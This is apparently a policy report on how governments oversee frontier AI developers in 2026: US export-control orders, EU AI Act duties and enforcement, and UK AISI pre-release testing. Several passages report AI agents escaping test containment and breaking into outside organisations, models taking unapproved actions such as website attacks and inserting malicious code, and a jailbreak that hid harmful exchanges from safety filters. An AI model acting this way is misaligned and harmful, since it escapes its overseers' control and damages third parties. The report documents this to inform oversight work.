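A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, and customers send it requests over the internet. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two legal grounds Lutnick cited for treating this access as an export. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries.

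The second ground matches the danger described in the letter, but the rule concerns particular countries, while Lutnick's order covered every foreign national, including Canadians. Mayer Brown calls that reach unprecedented. The first ground has no list of countries, but it applies only if the model counts as a controlled technology and using it counts as an export, re-export or transfer.

Both points are doubtful. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify any such item. On access, BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014, in opinions still on its website, that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the customer receives neither the technology nor the source code. In a 2016 rule, it added that potential access alone does not release a technology.

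Congress is also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access. Mayer Brown infers from the bill that BIS lacks that authority now. This is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

Besides the argument from distillation, the government could use a theory from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who suggested that a model's individual answers might count as technology if they contain information needed to develop a controlled item. This would avoid the dispute over whether technology is released to the user, because the user plainly receives the answer. The Harvard Law Review essay argues in response that Lutnick's order covered the models themselves and did not mention particular answers. The order is easier to defend for foreign employees of Anthropic who work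 directly with the weights, since they do have access to the technology.

Other laws might not have worked better. Treasury sanctions already restrict some cloud services to Russia, but the statute behind them exempts "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead publish a control for models above stated technical limits. That would give every developer advance notice of the rule, which was the main thing missing in June.

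On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive struck down. Commerce withdrew the directive a week later, so the suit may now be moot. If so, the legal theory would remain untested in court, and Commerce could try it again.

### What "voluntary" means with this power in the background

In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that developers who ignore the order's pathway now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models. His answer implied that he might use export controls against a developer that declined a voluntary review.

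The procedure is still legally voluntary, but a developer that stays out cannot count on keeping its model available. An export order takes effect immediately and, as Kessler told the committee, does not need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that a licence application requires. Even a company with a strong legal case could lose weeks of business before a judge ruled, so the threat of an order may persuade developers to take part even if its legal basis is weak.

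The government also has not publicly promised to spare developers that take part, and Anthropic's earlier cooperation did not protect it in June. Just Security reported speculation that officials had singled the company out because the Department of War had already labelled it a supply-chain risk. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests the concern extended beyond one company. Still, the government has not explained why it gave Anthropic an order but OpenAI a request.

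OpenAI's Sam Altman did not object to extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". A government that tests a model and reports a flaw is advising the developer, who still makes the decision. If it also approves the list of early users, it has much of the power of a licensing authority, without the published criteria or right of appeal that a licensing law would normally provide.

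Developers and their business customers can limit the damage from a sudden order. The June order became a total shutdown because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so a developer that can verify nationality might at least keep serving Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises business customers to find every internal tool that calls a frontier model, including tools that switch to the newest one automatically, and to review which foreign employees can reach it. A fallback model also helps, as long as the customer has checked that it meets the same contractual and legal requirements.

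### The Super Intelligence Force

Kessler told the committee that he expected more rules on frontier releases. Any proposals for such rules may now come through the Super Intelligence Force, an interagency body that President Trump announced on 4 October 2026. Gizmodo reported that month that Trump had named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head it. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the rest of its leadership only as senior officials.

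The Force is to coordinate federal policy and consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so the report is due on 1 February 2027 if the period runs from the announcement.

This mandate does not let the Force demand a model, fine a developer or stop a release. Its members keep their own agencies' powers, so a recommendation from the Force could still lead to an order from Commerce. The Force may also help officials settle their differences before acting, which they did not do well in June. On 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), members of the administration's "AI task force", probably the same body, met companies that had signed the White House's voluntary safety accord. They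 set dates for putting the accord into effect, though these also depend on the companies' consent.

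## Complying with the EU AI Office

A developer that offers a general-purpose model in the European Union has duties under the AI Act wherever its headquarters are. The EU AI Office enforces them directly, so the developer deals with one supervisor instead of 27 national ones. The developer can launch without a permit, but it must work out for itself which rules apply, notify the Office if its model is powerful enough to require it, and be able to prove later that it complied.

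### Which rules apply to a model

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add a rough numerical test to the Act's definition of a general-purpose model. A model normally meets the definition if its training took more than 10^23 operations (single additions or multiplications) and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A model trained with that much computation that only transcribes speech would not meet it, because it does one narrow task.

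Some general-purpose models also carry systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable ones. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, the dangers the Commission has in mind are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. These are hard to measure directly, so the Act uses computing power as a stand-in. Article 51 presumes systemic risk once a model's training takes more than 10^25 operations in total.

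Developers can estimate that total with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model learns, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate the correction. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, or 3.6 times the 10^25 threshold. It passes the threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens, less than a third of the way through training. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same data would need 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold.

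The formula assumes that a model uses every parameter for every token. Developers of models that use only some parameters for each token should count only the active ones. The threshold applies to cumulative computation, so the estimate must include later stages such as fine-tuning. A developer whose estimate is slightly under 10^25 should check it against its computing records.

A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, though the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Its criteria include the number of parameters, dataset size and number of registered users, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The institute is a non-profit that works on risks from AI and runs a website explaining the Act.

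The duties already apply to models that came onto the EU market on or after 2 August 2025. Providers of older models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The firm advises providers to record which of their models they think the rules cover, and why.

### Notification and the legal duties

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the 10^25 threshold or of learning that its model will pass it. Training runs on this scale take months to plan, so the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model knows before training starts that it will pass the threshold, and it should notify the Commission then. The Office can therefore learn about a model long before customers do.

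Article 53 applies to every general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give the companies that build on its model the information they need. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of its training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

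Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, and assess and reduce the systemic risks it finds. It must also track serious incidents, report them to the Office, and protect the model and the computers that hold it from attack. The article doesn't specify how many tests are enough or how strong the protection has to be, but providers can find more detail in the Code of Practice.

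### The Code of Practice and the alternative

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters cover the duties in Article 53 and are meant for all providers. The Safety and Security chapter covers the duties in Article 55 and is meant only for providers of models with systemic risk. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

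#### What the Safety and Security chapter requires

Independent experts from industry, academia and policymaking led the drafting of this chapter for nine months, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute website. Much of the chapter concerns two documents. The developer sets out in a Safety and Security Framework how it will identify and analyse systemic risks, how much risk it will accept and what it will do when a model exceeds that level. In a Model Report, it applies the framework to one model and explains to the Office why the remaining risk is acceptable. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market.

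The chapter also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident. The developer has two days if its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and up to fifteen days for some other harms, such as serious damage to someone's health. These periods start when the developer learns that its model was involved, so a company with poor monitoring may report long after the incident without missing a deadline.

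According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), Commitment 8 of the chapter requires a developer to assign four roles for managing risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In a typical company, a board committee would oversee the risk, and the executives in charge of research or products would own it. A risk officer would support and monitor those executives, and auditors would check that the arrangement works. Each role needs enough staff, money, information and computing power. The roles are separated so that an executive who wants to launch a model isn't the only person judging whether it is safe.

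The developer must normally also bring in outside evaluators. In October 2026 the Office published the results of a workshop on how to score these evaluators' qualifications and independence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should have expertise in the relevant risks and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The Office described these as its current views, which may change. It is now looking at a more intensive method, in which evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal models, staff and documents. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on this method in January 2027.

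#### Who signed

The European Commission's list had 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The list has shrunk since August 2025, when about 26 companies had signed, but these large developers have all stayed on it. Some signatories are much smaller, such as the French company Pleias.

xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. Meta declined to sign at all. It argued that the Code would get in the way of innovation and that Europe was taking the wrong approach to AI, as reported in Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Google signed but voiced similar worries about innovation. The Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either, according to a copy of the Wikipedia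 article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and the Commission's list does not include them.

#### What signing changes in law

Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary and has no deadline. A provider that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must demonstrate compliance in its own way. It could write its own risk framework and show the Office, duty by duty, how it satisfies Article 55. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) confirms that providers are free to do so. This gives a company more freedom, but the Office will probably ask more questions because it has to assess an unfamiliar approach.

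Companies that sign the EU code of practice get what the European Commission's *General FAQ* calls "increased trust". Christoph explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, companies that don't sign can expect more information requests and will have to give more detail. Bertuzzi (2025) also expected signatories to face smaller fines (*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*).

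Signing the Code is no defence for a developer that then breaks its commitments, and it does not give the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would. Nor does it prevent scrutiny, since the two companies the Office has questioned most closely in public, OpenAI and Anthropic, have both signed.

### What the Office can demand

Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to use a sequence of powers, from asking questions to removing a model from the market. It can start by using Article 91 to request documents and any other information it needs to check compliance with Articles 53 and 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of possible fines.

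If a provider's answers are not enough, the Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. Before demanding access, it may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. A provider that has kept good records may be able to settle the matter then.

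When the Office finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, Article 93 lets it order the provider to comply or to reduce the risk. In the most serious cases, it can order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider can instead offer commitments, such as stronger filters or a delay to one feature. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them legally binding and close that part of the case. This procedure, which is similar to one in EU competition law, is quicker than a contested case, but the public may learn less about what went wrong.

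#### Alerts from the scientific panel

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts helps the Office find problems. The European Commission appointed the experts in June 2026. According to the Commission, they serve renewable 24-month terms, and most of them work in academia. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is the vice-chair.

The panel can vote by simple majority to send the Office a "qualified alert" about a model. The alert must include the panel's reasons, the relevant facts and the provider's contact details. It allows the Office to use its powers to request information, evaluate the model or require changes, and it may lead the Commission to designate a model that is below the compute threshold. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, does not mention any alerts.

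Companies that build on someone else's model can also complain to the Office if they think the provider has broken the Act, and the Office has opened a whistleblower tool. These channels may be more useful than the panel for finding breaches, because a customer or an employee can see things that an outside scientist cannot.

#### How large a fine can be

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that breaches the Act intentionally or through negligence. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum is €15 million, which is 15% of its turnover. The Commission must consider the nature,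 gravity and duration of the breach, so most fines should fall well below the maximum.

The same maximum fine applies to a provider that gives a misleading answer or blocks an evaluation. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million, but Mondaq attributes those figures to Article 99, which concerns AI systems. Article 101 supports Mondaq's reading. A developer with a safe model could therefore still face the maximum fine for concealing documents about it.

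### What the Office has done so far

In the year before it had these powers, the Office received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them about how they assess and reduce risks. The European Commission calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" and expects them to continue and perhaps intensify. It may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not enough.

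The first formal requests for information came three weeks after the powers took effect. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late because Euractiv reported the requests on 26 August in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

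The Commission sent one set of questions to developers of some of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that it wanted to know how they keep people or AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model after release. The Commission did not write to every provider, because it had already been in close dialogue with some. It sent another set of questions to more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

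Lawyers describe the force of these requests differently. Mondaq calls them legally binding, but Mätzler reports that their title was "Simple request for information". Euractiv explains that companies must answer, although the Commission can fine them for not answering only after a second request. A provider gains little by waiting for the second request, and a careless answer to the first is unwise because incorrect or incomplete information can itself lead to a fine.

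#### The summer's escaped agents

The next requests concerned AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. In July OpenAI disclosed that agents in a test had broken out of their environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a model had broken into three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the Commission, but the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in October by *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

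On 6 November the Office sent both companies more questions, which the scientific panel helped to write. They covered every case of a model breaching containment, any effect on the EU and what each company had changed afterwards. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as acknowledging that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, which is a weakness in a system that relies on developers to report their own accidents.

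The companies may have a legal defence. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the incidents. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

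The official's reading makes sense as policy, since an exemption for the laboratory should not cover a break-in at another company. Its legal basis is less certain, and a court may eventually have to decide the question. The Act's duties apply to models on the market, and it is unclear whether an escaped model counts as being on the market. The Commission's case would be easier if the model was already on sale when the developer tested it. The Commission could also argue that the developer had assessed the risks badly, an argument that would not depend on where the harm occurred.

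The Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* (4 December). A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It has not yet used its stronger powers, which cover model access, changes and fines, against either company.

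### What the 2026 Omnibus added

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect in summer 2026, did not change the duties for general-purpose models but expanded the Office's supervision to more AI systems. An AI system is a finished application, such as a chatbot, that has a model as one of its components. The Office is now the sole supervisor of AI systems built by the same company or corporate group as the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI systems built into the very large online platforms and search engines that the EU regulates under its Digital Services Act.

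If a developer sells access to its model and also runs its own chatbot, the Office supervises both. If a bank builds a customer-service assistant on the same model, the Office still supervises the model, but a national authority supervises the assistant.

For the systems it supervises, the Office can inspect a company's premises and interview people there. Mondaq describes these powers as part of the rules for systems, so a developer that offers only a model would not face them on that basis. The Office can also seek information about a system through a simple request or a formal decision. A company may ignore a simple request but can be fined for giving false information in reply. Under a formal decision, it can also be fined for an incomplete reply.

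The Omnibus also postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The Office must still carry out its work on general-purpose models.

### Staff, speed, politics and cost

Critics doubt that the Office has enough people. It had more than 100 staff a year after its launch in June 2024, according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*, and more than 125 by May 2026, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a later count of more than 140. Just over 40 of them work in the AI Safety unit, while most do other work, such as promoting the use of AI in health care and industry.

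The think tank Pour Demain recommended that the AI Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Office's comparable staff are the 40 or so people in its safety unit, presumably with help from some lawyers in the compliance unit. The Office therefore has perhaps a quarter to a third of the staff Pour Demain thinks it will need, and the Omnibus has since given it more to do.

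The Office does not have to do all the testing itself. The Act makes developers evaluate their own models and hand over the evidence, and the Office can call on the scientific panel, outside experts and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds. These arrangements work well for routine supervision, but they would be less adequate in a disputed case against a large developer. A few specialists would have to examine an unfamiliar model while the company's lawyers contested each step, and outside experts could help them with the science but not make the decisions for them.

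The Office has also arguably been slow to act. The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, the Commission took until December to prepare formal proceedings, which may be delayed until January. The US Commerce Department, by contrast, imposed and lifted restrictions on Anthropic's models within three weeks.

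Some of this criticism is unfair. The Office couldn't compel anyone before August 2026, so the wait for Mythos mainly shows why it needed the power. The Commission began proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act within months of the main duties taking effect. Neither that case nor the others it opened early led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that they still made platforms take the law seriously. A provider also benefits from written questions and a chance to reply, which Anthropic did not get in Washington. The delay is harder to excuse if a model is still causing harm. The law allows the Office to have a model restricted, but nobody knows yet how quickly it could do so in an emergency.

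Politics may also hold the Office back. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. The Next Web reported that he threatened "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. The Office is part of the Commission, which also conducts the EU's trade negotiations, so its leaders have to weigh an AI case against other interests. An independent agency would have more protection from that pressure.

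The Commission has nonetheless sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic since the tariff threat, and is reportedly preparing to investigate them. This is evidence against the claim that politics has paralysed enforcement. However, the EU risks little by requesting information, and a large fine or a withdrawal order would be a much harder test. If the Commission doesn't open proceedings, or if they end in vague commitments, that claim will look stronger.

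Developers complain about the burden. Meta thinks the Code holds back innovation, and American companies now face government interest in their new models in both the United States and Europe, with different thresholds and timetables. Many providers seem to have found even the basic duties hard or unwelcome, judging by the requests sent to more than 30 companies about training data.

The Act partly limits the burden of compliance through its thresholds. A provider whose model was trained with less than 10^25 operations normally has duties only on documentation, information for downstream providers, copyright and training data. The expensive work on evaluations, incidents and security falls on companies that can afford larger training runs, and many of them already do much of it. A company that dislikes the Code can choose another way to comply. Complaints about the burden have more force for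 small providers, because the maximum fine is at least €15 million regardless of turnover and they don't have billions in revenue to cover legal costs.

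## Working with the UK institute and other national institutes

Britain has no supervisor of AI developers like the EU AI Office. UK AISI tests frontier models before release, but only with the developer's consent, and most other national institutes also need consent. The large American developers have nonetheless given UK AISI early access for years. The White House caused the clearest interruption to that access in September 2026.

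### The institute's place in government

UK AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until the government abolished that department in July 2026. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reported that AI policy and engagement with the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. At the end of November, the institute's website still listed DSIT as its parent department. The change puts the officials who deal with the institute closer to the prime minister but gives the institute no new legal power.

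The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία*. That is roughly eight times CAISI's regular $10 million. In October 2026 the government promised a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. This equals almost two years of the present budget. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, and its senior scientists have led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. With that money and staff, it can test more models at once than CAISI and spend longer on each.

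### What a developer hands over and gets back

No law specifies what a developer must supply, so each company agrees on this with the institute. Anthropic and OpenAI described their arrangements in September 2025. Anthropic gave testers several versions of its system, from one with no safeguards to one with all of them, and showed them the scores its filters gave each exchange. It also shared internal documents on how the safeguards worked and where they had failed. OpenAI supplied versions of its models that would not refuse requests, along with the internal reasoning of the system that monitors for misuse.

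This is much more than a customer gets, and it saves testers time. Testers who see only a refusal have to guess whether the model declined or a filter stopped the answer. If they can see the filter's score, they know which layer they have to get past, and the developer learns which layer is weak.

In return, the developer gets reports of specific flaws while it can still fix them. OpenAI said that UK AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports, some of which led to engineering changes. Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards after the institute found a jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges from the filters. However, the companies chose which successes to describe, and neither published the full reports.

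### What the institute publishes

UK AISI publishes research methods and general findings, such as its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and sometimes results that are awkward for developers. In August 2026 it announced that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unapproved actions during evaluations, including attacks on websites and attempts to insert malicious code, as Reporter.gr noted. The institute generally gives the details of a working jailbreak only to the developer, because publishing them before a fix is ready would help attackers. Outsiders therefore see only some of its work, but more than CAISI has offered since June.

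On 30 November the institute published a letter from its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the directors' warning that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. The directors believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, though they were "highly uncertain". Few government bodies have made such a strong statement about the industry they depend on for access.

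But Burnham had asked the institute to publish the letter, and it supported his plans for an international agreement. A finding that embarrassed the government would be a better test of the institute's independence. In a letter of 7 September, the chair of the Commons' Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that a request for a meeting with the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

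### Why developers cooperate, and when access fails

As in the United States, developers cooperate partly to get early warning of flaws. They also want good relations with a government that buys technology. When DSIT announced the institute's change of name in February 2025, its press release quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who hoped to explore how Claude could improve British public services and promised to keep working closely with the institute. The release doesn't make one a condition of the other, but a company that hopes to sell to the government has little to gain by refusing its testers. Cooperation also weakens the argument for making testing compulsory by law.

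In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Three months later Anthropic left the institute out of pre-release testing for the first time when it launched Mythos 5.1. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes de Zoete's explanation to MPs that no organisation outside the United States had access. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had given the institute no explanation.

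The reason became clearer on 22 September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

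A senior US official called this "our policy with every new frontier model". UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release earlier that month, so the policy was either newer than he suggested or allowed British testers in once American testers had finished. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports the official's explanation that Washington wanted to secure US systems before partners saw the models. That is a reasonable aim when a model can find unknown flaws in American software, but it means that a second group of testers that has found flaws in these companies' models starts late or not at all.

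The policy did not last long. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would again be able to test the most powerful models before release. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that testing had resumed and included Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports Narayan's view that a country relying on another's technology must be "clear-eyed" about how long any outcome will last.

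An American developer that wants British test results should therefore allow for US testers going first again. If they used 20 of the 30 days that the US executive order allows before a release to partners, UK AISI would have ten left. The developer could start earlier or accept that some British findings will arrive after launch.

### Whether the institute should have legal powers

The government has long held that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, by the regulators that already know each sector. A minister gave that answer in July 2025 when an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

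Keeping the institute out of regulation may have practical benefits. Engineers may speak more openly to testers who cannot fine their company, and may share internal documents that a lawyer would withhold from an enforcement agency. De Zoete credits "trusted relationships" for the range of models his staff can test. An informal arrangement can also change within days when a new kind of model needs a new kind of test. Recruitment may be easier too, because researchers who would leave an AI company for a research job might not do so for casework.

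Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group of MPs and peers, took the opposite view on 14 September 2026. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* notes that UK AISI lacks statutory power and that British regulators cannot test a system before its release or prevent the release if the risk is unacceptable. Existing law applies mainly when someone uses an AI system, so it burdens a model's users more than its designers. The committee wants an AI bill with heavier duties for riskier systems and a single AI regulator able to enforce them.

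The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, saw a smaller gap. It told the committee that the privacy problems were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. That evidence concerns personal data, where Britain already has a regulator with strong powers. It has little bearing on a model that can attack a power grid, since no British regulator is responsible for testing such a model before release.

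In November a Commons committee proposed a way to keep the institute's advantages. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* describes a plan in which ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, UK AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules. The regulator could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training, and delay or block a release. Developers would have to give independent evaluators meaningful access and report incidents.

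This division is better than making the institute a regulator, but it wouldn't fully protect the trust between testers and developers, because a developer would know that anything it showed the institute might become evidence for the regulator. Parliament could reduce that problem by limiting what the institute may pass on, but a rule that stopped the institute from telling the regulator about a serious danger would defeat the purpose.

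A British statute would not have completely solved September's problem either. It would let the UK require access as a condition of doing business there, which would be effective against a developer that simply preferred not to cooperate. But if the US government forbade the developer to share the model, the developer would have to break one country's law or delay its British launch. Britain would have more leverage than it has now, but British customers might wait longer for new models.

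### Whether a bill has followed

By the end of November 2026, the government had not introduced an AI bill. Alex Sobel, who chairs the human rights committee, put forward his own Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the bill lacked government support and was unlikely to become law, although ministers were exploring narrower measures. The government's deadline for answering Sobel's committee has since passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

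In October, Narayan made a broad promise in his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*: "We will legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" in the accompanying measures. She also warned that a proposed duty to report incidents might fall only on the victims, meaning the operators of essential services (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

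That duty might become part of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. The bill toughens security rules for services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres, and requires reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. In its account of Burnham's plans on 30 November, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) mentions only this bill. Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by UK AISI, so the arrangement remains voluntary.

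### Institutes in other countries

Other governments have mostly copied the British model of a technical body without enforcement powers. The table describes the institutes as their governments set them up between 2024 and early 2026.

| Country | Institute and host | Legal power | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, in the Information-technology Promotion Agency | None | Guides to evaluation and red-teaming |
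| Singapore | AI Safety Institute, at Nanyang Technological University's Digital Trust Centre | None | Testing methods, including tests across languages |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, in a state electronics research institute | None of its own; the science ministry can investigate and order changes | Risk evaluation and safety research |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute, in the federal innovation department | None | Research, partly through outside scientists |
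| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute, a network of institutions under the IT ministry | None | Research and tools suited to Indian languages and conditions |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute, in the industry department | None | Testing and technical advice to government |
| China | China AI Safety and Development Association, a group of universities and research bodies | None of its own; the internet regulator can block services | Research and exchanges with foreign experts |

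In South Korea and China, authorities other than the national institutes hold the powers to compel companies. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, lets the science ministry investigate suspected breaches and order a company to correct them. The order matters more than the fine, which is at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a negligible sum for a frontier developer.

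China's rules are stricter. Since 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion has had to undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Much of that assessment concerns political content, so a service may pass it without the tests for weapons and cyberattacks that UK AISI runs.

A developer with limited time has little reason to approach all seven and would do better to start with countries where it expects many users, particularly if its own tests are mainly in English. Canada's institute also uses the abbreviation CAISI, so a company that announces testing "by CAISI" should state which country it means.

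### The international network and its joint tests

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India were not among them. In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and UK AISI took over as its coordinator, as a minister told MPs (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). The new name drops "safety", as the British and American institutes had already done, and describes the network's work more accurately, since members compare methods and do not supervise anyone.

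The network ran its first joint exercise, a small pilot, in 2024. American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, ability to work in several languages, and whether it invented facts that weren't in a text it had to use. They found that small differences in how each team ran a test could affect the score, so two institutes can report different results for the same model even if neither made a mistake.

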